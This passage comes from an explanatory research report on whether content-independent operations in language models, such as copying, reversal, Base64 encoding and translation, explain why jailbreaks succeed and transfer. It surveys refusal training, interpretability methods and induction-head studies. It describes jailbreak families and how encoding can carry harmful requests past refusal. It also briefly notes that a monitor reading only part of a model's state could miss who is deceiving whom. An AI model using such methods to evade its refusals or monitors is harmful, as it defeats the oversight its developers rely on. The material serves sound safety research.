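# Content-Independent Operations in Language Models and the Transfer of Jailbreaks

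## How a language model reads a prompt, and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing which words are likely to come next. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model whose developers have trained it further to answer questions and to decline some of them. These models can also perform mechanical operations on text, such as copying a passage, reversing a word, translating a sentence, or writing it in Base64, a code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Such an operation can be called content-independent because its rule stays the same whatever the text says. Reversing "stone" to get "enots", for example, takes the same steps as reversing an insult.

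These operations matter for safety because some prompts that get past a model's refusals apply one to a request. If the operation doesn't depend on what the text says, that may also explain why a trick that worked on one request or model works on another. Testing this idea requires knowing roughly what happens inside a model between the prompt and the reply.

### From tokens to the next word

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining the insides of models to non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

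The residual stream is the vector at a token's position, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. After any layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers up to that point. The model Gaperon, for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

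In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves. In principle, a head could therefore copy whatever is at a certain position, regardless of its content. They also introduced the name "induction heads" for heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

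Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. A final step, the unembedding, turns the vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the extended text. If it decodes a scrambled sentence by writing out the plain words, later positions can therefore use them. If it works on the sentence without writing them out, the plain words exist, if at all, only as numbers in the stream.

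In chat models, software wraps the user's request in marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their measurements at the markers that follow the request, because by then the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer.

### How safety training teaches refusal

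Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict ordinary text, not to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, most simply through imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts paired with the answers they want and adjust it until those answers become more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and are paired with refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that it is often enough for such pairs to make up about 5% of the training examples for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

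Other methods work from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Direct preference optimisation needs no second model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *RISA* (2026) reviews both, along with training from written principles, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and learns from the revisions. Developers can also train a model on examples in which written reasoning comes before the decision to answer or refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares this method with plain imitation and a form of preference optimisation. Too much safety tuning makes a model start to refuse harmless requests as well.

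Plain imitation and preference training give a model examples without specifying which property of a request makes refusal the right answer. The model learns some regularity that fits the examples, which may be the harm in what the user wants or something shallower, such as certain words or the general look of the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) offers the more hopeful hypothesis that pretraining leaves a model with many separate concepts of particular harms, and that fine-tuning connects them to form a general "harmful request" signal that triggers refusal.

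*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The paper calls this approach brittle because it depends on the intent the prompt implies, and users can conceal their intent. The newer method scores the final answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A plainly unsafe answer has s = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. This change matters for the argument in this report because an operation that disguises the harm in a request may not disguise it in the reply.

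### Four tools for looking inside

Ablation means turning off a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to see what depends on it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives a harmless example in which researchers zeroed the neurons that respond specifically to Chinese, and the model switched to English. Researchers can also ablate a direction, which is a line in the space of possible vectors along which some property varies. They do this by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along that line.

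Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and a matching one about the Colosseum. When they copy the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second, the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, so this state was enough to produce the different answer. The technique has several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

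Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. To find the direction, researchers commonly take the model's average state on prompts that have some property and subtract its average state on prompts that lack it. They then multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it. Arditi and colleagues did this with a refusal direction, which causes refusals when added and stops them when removed. With the direction added, a model that had listed the health benefits of yoga refused to do so, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

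The logit lens applies the unembedding at a middle layer to get the model's provisional next word at that point. In the Eiffel Tower example, applying it to the state above "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. *MicroLens* (2026) lists two refinements: the tuned lens, which applies a separately learned correction at each layer, and the J-lens, which uses an average estimate of how a change at that layer affects the top of the model.

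In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate ablation and patching as strong causal evidence, and the logit lens as correlational. A word that ranks high at a middle layer may play no part in the answer, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word. Zhang and colleagues are also wary of probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off the residual stream, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the warning that a patching result holds only for the chosen pair of prompts and the chosen measure, and does not fully explain how the model works.

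### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Catalogues of jailbreaks are long and differ from one another. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts them into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, claims of special privilege, overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and the gradual corruption of a conversation. Five broad kinds are enough for the question here.

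A persona jailbreak asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Rewording keeps the request and changes its phrasing. Encoding rewrites the request in other symbols, for example with a cipher. A low-resource language jailbreak makes the request in a language with little text in the training data. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to people, that a search program finds and adds to the request. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes white-box attacks, which need access to a model's internals, from black-box attacks, which need only the ability to send it prompts. Researchers still test new defences against persona, cipher, multilingual and suffix attacks, for instance in *TERM* (2026).

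Giarrusso and colleagues connect these kinds with two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. In "competing objectives", a prompt brings the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions into conflict with its training to be safe. In "mismatched generalization", the model can handle a form of text that its safety training did not cover. Encodings and rare languages are the standard examples of mismatched generalization. They are also the jailbreaks that transform the whole request, whereas a persona changes only the text around it.

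### The argument in four premises

The idea that content-independent operations explain both why jailbreaks work and why they spread comes down to four claims.

1. Language models run operations on text that work the same way on any content.
2. Refusal depends on the model's recognising harmful content.
3. An operation can carry harmful content through to the output without that recognition leading to a refusal.
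4. Because the operation is the same for every request, and perhaps in every model, a jailbreak built on it transfers: it succeeds on requests, kinds of prompt or models for which nobody designed it.

One claim can be true while another is false. A model might use a single mechanism to reverse any text and still refuse every harmful request written in reverse. A jailbreak might also transfer widely for reasons unrelated to operations on text.

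Good performance alone is weak evidence that models have content-independent operations, because a model may have seen a particular phrase and its translation many times in training. Nonsense strings are a better test, because if a model reverses random letters about as well as common words, memorization cannot explain its performance. Stronger evidence would come from finding the components responsible and showing that ablating them impairs the operation equally for every topic, or that patching their activations from one text into another transfers the operation but not the content. The claim would be weaker if accuracy dropped sharply on improbable text, or if different topics relied on different components.

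The second premise, that refusal depends on recognizing harmful content, needs testing because a model might refuse encoded text just because it is encoded. Researchers can check this by sending harmless requests in the same form and computing the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. A wide gap means that content matters, while a gap near zero, with plenty of refusals on both sides, means that the model is reacting to the form. If removing the model's internal signal for harmfulness also stops refusals, and adding it to a harmless request produces one, then recognition causes refusal, as the argument requires. In models trained the way OpenAI describes for GPT-5, the recognition that matters may be of harm in the reply rather than in the request.

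Harmful content could get through to the output in two ways. The model may never register the harm, because the operation handles the text as symbols without working out what they mean. Or it may register the harm and answer anyway, because the signal is too weak, comes too late or fails to reach whatever produces the refusal. Both would support the third premise, but they call for different fixes, so it is worth measuring the harm signal and the refusal signal separately while a model works on a disguised request. Evidence against the premise would be that models recognised the content after decoding it and then refused, or that the harmful content never reached the output. A model that cannot read a cipher will often reply with nonsense, which a careless experiment would count as "no refusal" even though the reply is useless. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately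 because searching a reply for stock phrases of apology does not show whether the reply is coherent or harmful.

The hardest part of the last premise to establish is that jailbreaks transfer because of the shared operation, since evidence that they transfer does not show why. Arditi and colleagues distinguish general jailbreaks, which apply unchanged to any request, from prompt-specific ones, which an attacker optimises for each request. Only general jailbreaks offer a fair test across requests. The explanation gains support if a jailbreak works about as often on new requests as on old ones, and works on the models that can perform the operation well. It loses support if a model decodes two harmful requests equally well but refuses only one. Persona prompts and optimised suffixes are a useful comparison because neither transforms the request. If they transfer just as readily, something else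 must be able to produce transfer, perhaps the similarity of safety training across developers. Comparing outputs cannot establish the claim "perhaps in every model", because two models can both reverse a word correctly through different internal processes.

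## What it means for an operation to ignore content

The argument starts from the claim that language models run operations on text that work the same way on any content. The apparent examples include reversal, encoding and translation, which depend on the text to very different degrees. Someone who had never learned Greek could reverse a Greek sentence, or encode it with the right table, but could not translate it. Content independence therefore needs three grades. The strictest is rearrangement, which only moves symbols around. The next is table replacement, which swaps each symbol, or small group of symbols, for an entry in a fixed table. The loosest is harm-neutral operations, which use the meaning of a text but treat harmful and harmless meanings alike.

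### Rearrangement and the relabelling test

A test for rearrangement comes from programming language theory. In *Theorems for free!*, Wadler (1989) considered functions that accept a list of any type of item and cannot inspect the items. Such a function can only rearrange the list, so relabeling the items before applying it gives the same result as relabeling them afterwards.

For text, let p be a permutation of the vocabulary, a one-to-one relabelling that replaces each symbol in the same way wherever it occurs. An operation f passes the test if, for every text x and every p,

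f(p(x)) = p(f(x)).

Copying passes the test because f(x) = x, so f(p(x)) and p(f(x)) both equal p(x). Reversal also passes. For a text x₁x₂…xₙ, relabelling and then reversing gives p(xₙ)…p(x₂)p(x₁), and so does reversing and then relabelling. For example, if p turns t into b, e into u and a into s, it turns "tea" into "bus", which reversed is "sub". Reversing "tea" first gives "aet", which p also turns into "sub".

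Wadler's example of an operation that doesn't ignore content is a function that removes odd numbers from a list. Applied to 1, 2, 3, it leaves 2, and adding one then gives 3. Adding one first gives 2, 3, 4, and removing the odd numbers then leaves 2 and 4. The order matters because the function has to check what each item is. A filter that deletes swear words fails to ignore content for the same reason.

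Anyone applying the test to a language model has to specify what counts as a symbol. Reversing "stone" rearranges its letters, but if the model receives the word as a single token, it has no sequence of tokens to rearrange and has to know how the word is spelled. The relabeling also has to be limited to the text being reversed and leave the instruction to reverse it unchanged.

An operation can pass the test with one-to-one relabellings without being a rearrangement. Wadler also discusses a function that removes adjacent duplicates, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 becomes 1, 2, 1. It passes because its output depends only on which neighbours match, and a one-to-one relabelling never changes that. It fails when relabellings can merge symbols. If both 1 and 2 become 5, the list 1, 2 ends up as 5, 5 when the function runs first and as a single 5 when the relabelling does. With merging allowed, only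 operations defined by position pass. If a text has n symbols that are all different, the output shows which position each of its symbols came from. Every other text of length n is a relabelling of that one, so f must draw on the same positions there too.

The difference matters because one-to-one relabelling preserves the pattern of repeats, which reveals a lot about a long text. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) describes models built to satisfy a version of the test. Such a model gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because one is a relabelling of the other. During training, every symbol got a new random vector in each text, so the model could learn nothing about any particular symbol. It still learned to predict English. After 511 characters its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character,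 was 3.38, against 2.00 for an ordinary model. Given text in a substitution cipher, a probe on its last layer recovered the key with 99.6% average precision by the end of the sequence. A process can recover most of what a text says without knowing the symbols in advance, so an operation that passes the one-to-one test might still depend on meaning.

### Replacement from a fixed table

A cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet turns "my cat" into "nz dbu". It fails the relabelling test, as does any cipher that changes even one letter. Suppose a cipher f replaces a with b, and let p be a relabelling that swaps b and c but leaves a alone. Applying p and then f to the text "a" gives "b", while applying f and then p gives "c".

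The cipher nevertheless ignores meaning. Table replacement must treat each piece of text independently of the pieces around it, so that encoding two pieces separately and joining the results is the same as encoding the whole. The table must also be drawn up without regard to meaning, which rules out a codebook with special entries for dangerous words.

In Base64 the pieces are groups of three bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, and an unaccented English letter usually takes up one byte. Under the standard, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the encoder splits each group's 24 bits into four sets of six and looks up each set in a table of 64 characters. The letters of "cat" have the codes 99, 97 and 116, which in binary are 01100011 01100001 01110100. Splitting these bits into sixes gives 011000 110110 000101 110100, or 24, 54, 5 and 52, which the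 table converts to Y2F0. If the text ends partway through a three-byte group, the encoder adds zeros and marks the missing bytes with equals signs.

A word's encoding therefore depends on its position in the text. The phrase "my cat" becomes bXkgY2F0, which ends with Y2F0, the code for "cat", but "a cat" becomes YSBjYXQ=, which does not contain that code. Someone who memorised the Base64 codes for whole words would often make mistakes.

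A model can get its table from training or from the prompt. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of small tests for model architectures, calls the first memorisation and the second recall. A model that can write Base64 unaided has memorised the table, but it would have to recall a cipher a user had just invented. The results also suggest that the grades are not a scale of difficulty. Almost all of the 24 architectures did well at memorising a fixed mapping with 10,000 three-token keys, while many struggled to copy 128 tokens in order.

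### Operations that use meaning

The right word in a translation depends on its neighbours, so a translator can't simply replace each word using a table. In German, "my cat" is "meine Katze" but "my dog" is "mein Hund", and a river bank and a savings bank need different nouns. Translation is harm-neutral because the result should mean what the original meant, whether the original was a greeting or a threat, so a translator who softened the threat would be translating badly.

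Here is the phrase "my cat" after copying, reversal, two kinds of encoding, and translation.

| Operation | Result | What the rule depends on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | my cat | Position | Rearrangement |
| Reversal | tac ym | Position | Rearrangement |
| One-place letter shift | nz dbu | Each letter | Table replacement |
| Base64 | bXkgY2F0 | Each group of three bytes | Table replacement |
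| Translation into German | meine Katze | Meaning and grammar | Harm-neutral |

Relabelling cannot test for harm-neutrality. The closest substitute is to compare harmful and harmless texts of similar length, vocabulary and grammar, though the texts never match perfectly.

The grade also affects which explanations of a jailbreak are plausible. A model could rearrange or look up symbols without working out what they mean, but it has to use the meaning of a whole sentence to translate it well. If it translates a harmful sentence without refusing, it is hard to argue that it lacked the information to recognise the harm. Translating single words is an exception, because a memorised word list is enough. For example, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, showed models pairs such as "cat" and "Katze" and then asked for the German for "dog".

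### Rule, accuracy and mechanism

"The model reverses any text in the same way" can mean that the rule for the task ignores content, that the model is equally accurate on all content, or that the same internal components reverse all content. None of these claims implies the others, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

Copying follows a very simple rule, but a model's accuracy at it depends on which tokens it copies. Niu and colleagues tested copying in the Pythia models, an open family that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again, and checked whether the model produced the target. On common words, every model with more than 400 million parameters was nearly perfect, which rules out memorisation as the explanation. But accuracy fell as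 the tokens became rarer. In the largest model, the correlation between accuracy and a token's place in the vocabulary list, where rarer tokens tend to come later, was −0.76.

A result in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) helps explain how this can happen. Relabeling the vocabulary and reordering the model's input and output tables to match leaves the predictions exactly the same, because the layers in between work on vectors, not token names. If the tables are not reordered, the predictions may change, because each token keeps the vector it acquired in training, and rare tokens have had less training. This unevenness is a fairly minor problem for the jailbreak argument, since many harmful requests contain only common words. In decoding, the probability of the plain text also matters. A difference in accuracy between harmful and harmless texts of equal rarity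 would be a more serious problem.

One rule can have many mechanisms. Addition, for example, works the same way for all numbers, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces models' answers to a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to particular numerical patterns. Different sums can therefore rely on different neurons. If the heuristics covered every case, a model could still be equally accurate on all sums, but any gaps would make its accuracy vary as well.

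A model can also be equally accurate on all topics without following a content-independent rule. For example, it could refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one by using a separate detector for each kind of harm. Its rule would depend entirely on content, and its components would differ from topic to topic. A single mechanism can also serve a rule that depends on content. Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found stops refusals on many harmful topics, but whether to refuse depends on content, and a model may decide correctly more often on some topics than on others.

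The most direct evidence about mechanism comes from studies of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can do a task when researchers replace the output of everything else with a fixed value. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model on ten string edits, all defined by position, and found a circuit for each. The circuits for the six edits on a single string, including copying and reversal, closely reproduced the full model's output on their own tasks, scoring above 0.94 out of 1. When the instruction was to swap the first and last symbols, the copying circuit still copied, and it scored 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks have different answers. This shows that a network can have components suited to one operation and not another. It is weaker evidence that the components are the same for all content, because the strings consisted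 of arbitrary symbols with no topics and the researchers fitted each circuit to thousands of strings at once. If different strings had used different components, the circuit could have included them all. A better test would fit separate circuits to texts on different topics and measure how much they overlap.

### Summaries, paraphrases, patterns and code

It is unclear whether summarising ignores content. In one of the *Tasklets* tests, a model must copy a sequence while leaving out every occurrence of one distractor symbol. This is table replacement, with the distractor mapped to nothing. A summariser has no such table and must judge what is important. It may apply the same standard to a recipe and a threat, which would make summarising harm-neutral. But two good summaries of one text may differ in whether they keep the dangerous detail, so summarising preserves content less reliably than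 translation does.

Paraphrasing, like translation, is content-independent as long as the instruction is only to keep the meaning. Rewriting a text politely depends on content, because it changes an insult more than a compliment. Jailbreaks that depend on rewording are poor evidence about operations inside the model, because the user does the rewording. The model receives plain language and has no operation to perform, whereas it has to decode a request sent in Base64.

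How far pattern completion ignores content depends on the pattern. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia et al., 2023) gives an example in which 5 3 0 becomes 3 5 and 7 6 1 becomes 6 7, so 4 8 5 should become 8 4. The rule is to swap the first two symbols and drop the third. Because it refers only to positions, it still works if the digits are consistently replaced with any other symbols. Continuing 2, 4, 6 with 8 would not work after such a replacement, because it depends on what the digits stand for.

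The same researchers ran something close to the relabelling test on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. It solved 85 of 800 puzzles from ARC, a collection of visual patterns written out as grids of digits. When they replaced the digits with random tokens, it solved about 44. Its accuracy on strings that it had to reverse, swap or repeat fell from 75% to 58%. The rules had not changed, so the familiar symbols must have helped, perhaps partly because some ARC puzzles were in the training data. The model is old, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence about current models. But it kept more than half of its performance, which suggests that some of the ability was independent of the symbols.

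Running code involves an interpreter, which applies the same rules to every program, and the program itself, which determines what happens to the text. A program might reverse its input, which is a rearrangement, or delete a certain name, which is not. A programmer can rename a variable throughout the code without changing the result but cannot rename the language's keywords, so relabelling works on only part of the code. A program that sends an email or deletes a file does more than transform text, so it falls outside the definition.

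### Storing a structure apart from its items

Content-independent operations are easy to confuse with filler-role binding, in which a model stores a structure separately from the items that fill it. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words but differ in which person (the filler) occupies which place in the event (the role).

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe one way to store such pairs. In a tensor product representation, each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a grid, written f ⊗ r, and the grids for all the pairs are added up. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

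f₂ ⊗ r₁st + f₁ ⊗ r₂nd + f₇ ⊗ r₃rd.

Multiplying the sum by a vector that gives 1 with the third role and 0 with the others leaves only f₇, which represents the item in third place. Reading the third place, then the second, then the first reverses the sequence, and the steps are the same for any numbers. This is one way a network could rearrange a sequence.

Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and compress it into one vector. When the researchers replaced that vector with one built from filler-role pairs, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In larger language models reading simple sentences, the same construction accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the vector at the full stop, so it captures much but not all of what is stored there.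 A transformer also needs this kind of encoding less for copying, because it keeps a separate vector for every token.

Other work finds that models bind entities to attributes when they read ordinary text. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to keep track of who loves what, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how it retrieves the right name. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds that models assign index numbers to entities and relations, then attach each attribute to one entity index and one relation index, like a spreadsheet cell with a row and a column. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), a single token position can hold information about several entities in separate slots.

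Binding is a way of storing information, while a content-independent operation is something done to a text, and a model can have either without the other. Applying a letter cipher doesn't require a record of who did what to whom, though recognising harm sometimes does. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model. In three models, their probes could read the roles almost perfectly from the residual stream, but did worse on the small part of the stream that the J-lens can put into words than on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only the J-lens part could therefore list the right concepts and miss who is deceiving whom, even though the model has stored that information.

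## How models copy and translate

Copying a text requires only the positions of its symbols, while translating it requires their meaning. Researchers have found attention heads in several open models that do much of the copying and much of the translating. They can therefore check whether the mechanism behind each operation ignores content, as well as whether the rule defining the operation does.

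### How an induction head copies

Take the text "Harry Potter opened the door. Harry", and suppose that each word is one token. A model that copies should continue with "Potter". An induction head produces this continuation with help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, a "previous-token head", looks one place back from every position and writes what it finds into the residual stream. The position of "Potter" now also holds the information that "Harry" came before it.
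2. At the second "Harry", the induction head searches the earlier positions for one that has "Harry" stored as its previous token. It finds the position of "Potter".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

After the model appends "Potter", the same steps lead from "Potter" to "opened", so the pair of heads can repeat a whole passage. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "Potter" and the second "Harry" initially share no information that a single head could match.

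The identity of "Potter" plays almost no part in step 2 and matters only in step 3, when the head copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head fetches the position number of the first "Harry", and the induction head attends to the position after it. Two models can therefore copy equally well using different internal steps.

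### Why researchers test with random tokens

A model could complete "Harry Potter" from memory, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do with random tokens. In one test, the model reads the same 25 random tokens four times, and the researchers measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one in earlier rounds. In another, they measure whether a head raises the score of whatever token it attends to. Random tokens rule out heads that rely on memory or meaning, including those that look for words that would fit well next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the procedure "content-agnostic" for this reason.

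Ablation shows that models depend on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance when predicting made-up token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

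A head that passes the random-token test can copy meaningless text, but it may also do other things. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against mixing up the definition by behaviour with the definition by mechanism. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions survived. The ideal pattern preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one added another 10%, which left about a quarter unaccounted for. Scherlis also found that the induction head's copying was partly fuzzy, extending to tokens with similar meanings.

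The test also leaves out the rarest tokens, and Niu and colleagues found that copying became less accurate for rare tokens.

### Copying when tokens repeat

An induction head looks for matching tokens, whatever those tokens are, so the rule passes the relabelling test only when the relabelling is one-to-one. If "Harry" and "Ron" became the same token, the text "Harry Potter met Ron Weasley. Harry" could continue with either "Potter" or "Weasley".

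Matching on several tokens at once resolves most such cases, but not a long run of one letter, where every stretch looks the same and nothing shows how much the model has already copied. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models were nearly perfect on random letters but often failed on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, too few or none at all. One would expect these errors from models that copy by matching, but outputs alone cannot establish the mechanism.

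For one class of models, Guo and colleagues proved that such errors are unavoidable. In these models, the only information about position is an adjustment to attention that depends on distance and levels off beyond some point. Identical tokens beyond that point make identical contributions to a head's running total. Computers round numbers, so adding the same amount over and over eventually leaves the total unchanged. If each number has p bits, this takes at most 2ᵖ additions. Let nₗ be the distance at which the adjustment levels off in layer l. For a model with D layers, the run length beyond which the predictions stop changing is at most

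κ = (n₁ + 2ᵖ) + (n₂ + 2ᵖ) + … + (n_D + 2ᵖ).

Suppose the model has to copy a run of b's longer than κ. After correctly writing the last b, it should stop, but its prediction is the same as it was one step earlier. It therefore keeps writing b's, and making its vectors wider doesn't prevent this.

The proof assumes that the model adds up the contributions one by one, and it doesn't cover rotary encoding, the Llama models' method of marking positions. But small models with rotary encoding had the same trouble in experiments. Near their longest training length, 2,000 letters, they copied 97% of random strings but on average only 26% of strings of one repeated letter, with large differences between training runs.

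The remedy is to copy by position. Guo and colleagues designed a two-layer model whose first layer records each token's distance from the marker that starts the original or the copy. It stores this distance as remainders after division by a few prime numbers. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, the 17th token gets the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4, and the 18th gets 3, 4, 7 and 5. After writing 17 tokens, the model finds the token in the original with the remainders 3, 4, 7 and 5 and copies it, even if it is the end marker.

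The remainders start to repeat after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 places. Models trained with this design on strings of up to 2,000 letters averaged at least 98% accuracy on lengths from 2,008 to 5,000. At 5,008, their accuracy on random strings was 0.35%. A collapse just where the remainders start to repeat is good evidence that the models were copying by position. Such copying would still work even if a relabelling merged symbols, so it meets the strictest standard of content independence, which induction heads do not meet.

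The shortfall is minor for the jailbreak argument. Harmful requests seldom contain hundreds of identical letters in a row, and when an induction head copies from the wrong position in such a run, the repetition causes the error, regardless of the text's meaning.

### Separate heads for tokens and words

Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same heads might also translate. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that passed the random-token test. When the model translated between English, French and German, this head attended to the word to be translated next. They noted that copying could be seen as translating English into English. If one mechanism did both, it would be hard to say that copying ignores meaning.

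In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found instead that the two tasks depend largely on different heads. They studied four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The idea came from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish a route that sounds out letters from one that recognises whole words. A patient who had lost the first route after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

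To find the heads, the researchers gave each head two scores, both based on the same pair of prompts. In the first prompt, a series of random tokens appears twice, so the model has something to copy. The second prompt replaces the first half with different tokens, which leaves the model nothing to copy. The researchers took a head's output from the first prompt, just before the next item was due, and patched it into the second.

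For the token copying score, the next item was another random token, and the score was the average rise in that token's probability. For the concept copying score, the next item was a name or word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The score was the rise in the probability of "ax", the token after next. A head that copies one token at a time would supply only "w", so a head that also makes "ax" more likely is probably copying the whole word. Some heads also raised the probability of the token after next in random sequences, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

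Few heads scored high on both measures. The two scores were unrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other models. The two groups of heads also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window", the next token to output, while the concept heads attended to "ane", the last token of the word. Earlier studies had found that models store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

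The researchers then ablated each group of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over random documents. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which was a copy of the first, a translation into English, or a list of synonyms, antonyms or capitalised versions. One task used strings of random tokens instead of words. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

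| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating into English | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

Copying English words still worked after either ablation because either group of heads can do it. The token heads are necessary only for copying nonsense, and the concept heads only for tasks that depend on meaning.

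The separation between concept heads and token heads was less clean in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Ablating the concept heads in OLMo also damaged the copying of nonsense, and ablating the token heads in Pythia also damaged translation. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the two routes may still be partly fused in that model, which had far less training than the others. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads seemed to help a little with translation.

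When asked to copy a whole sentence, Llama-2-7B did so word for word, but after the researchers ablated 32 token heads, it paraphrased the sentence instead. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", turned "in many cases" into "many times" and left out a remark about pleasure. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing. These are single examples, and the other models' versions of the code were wrong, so the concept heads evidently preserve the gist better than the details. But the paraphrases show that the models process meaning even during ordinary copying, which doesn't require it.

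A training experiment supports the same division. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters while ignoring its errors on every token that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. These tokens made up nearly a third of the text. By the end, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below that of an ordinary model. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying. Word translation did not suffer, with the altered model getting 6.1% right and the ordinary one 4.3%. Both figures are too low to show much about good translation, but they suggest that a model can start learning to translate without first becoming good at copying.

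### What the concept heads carry

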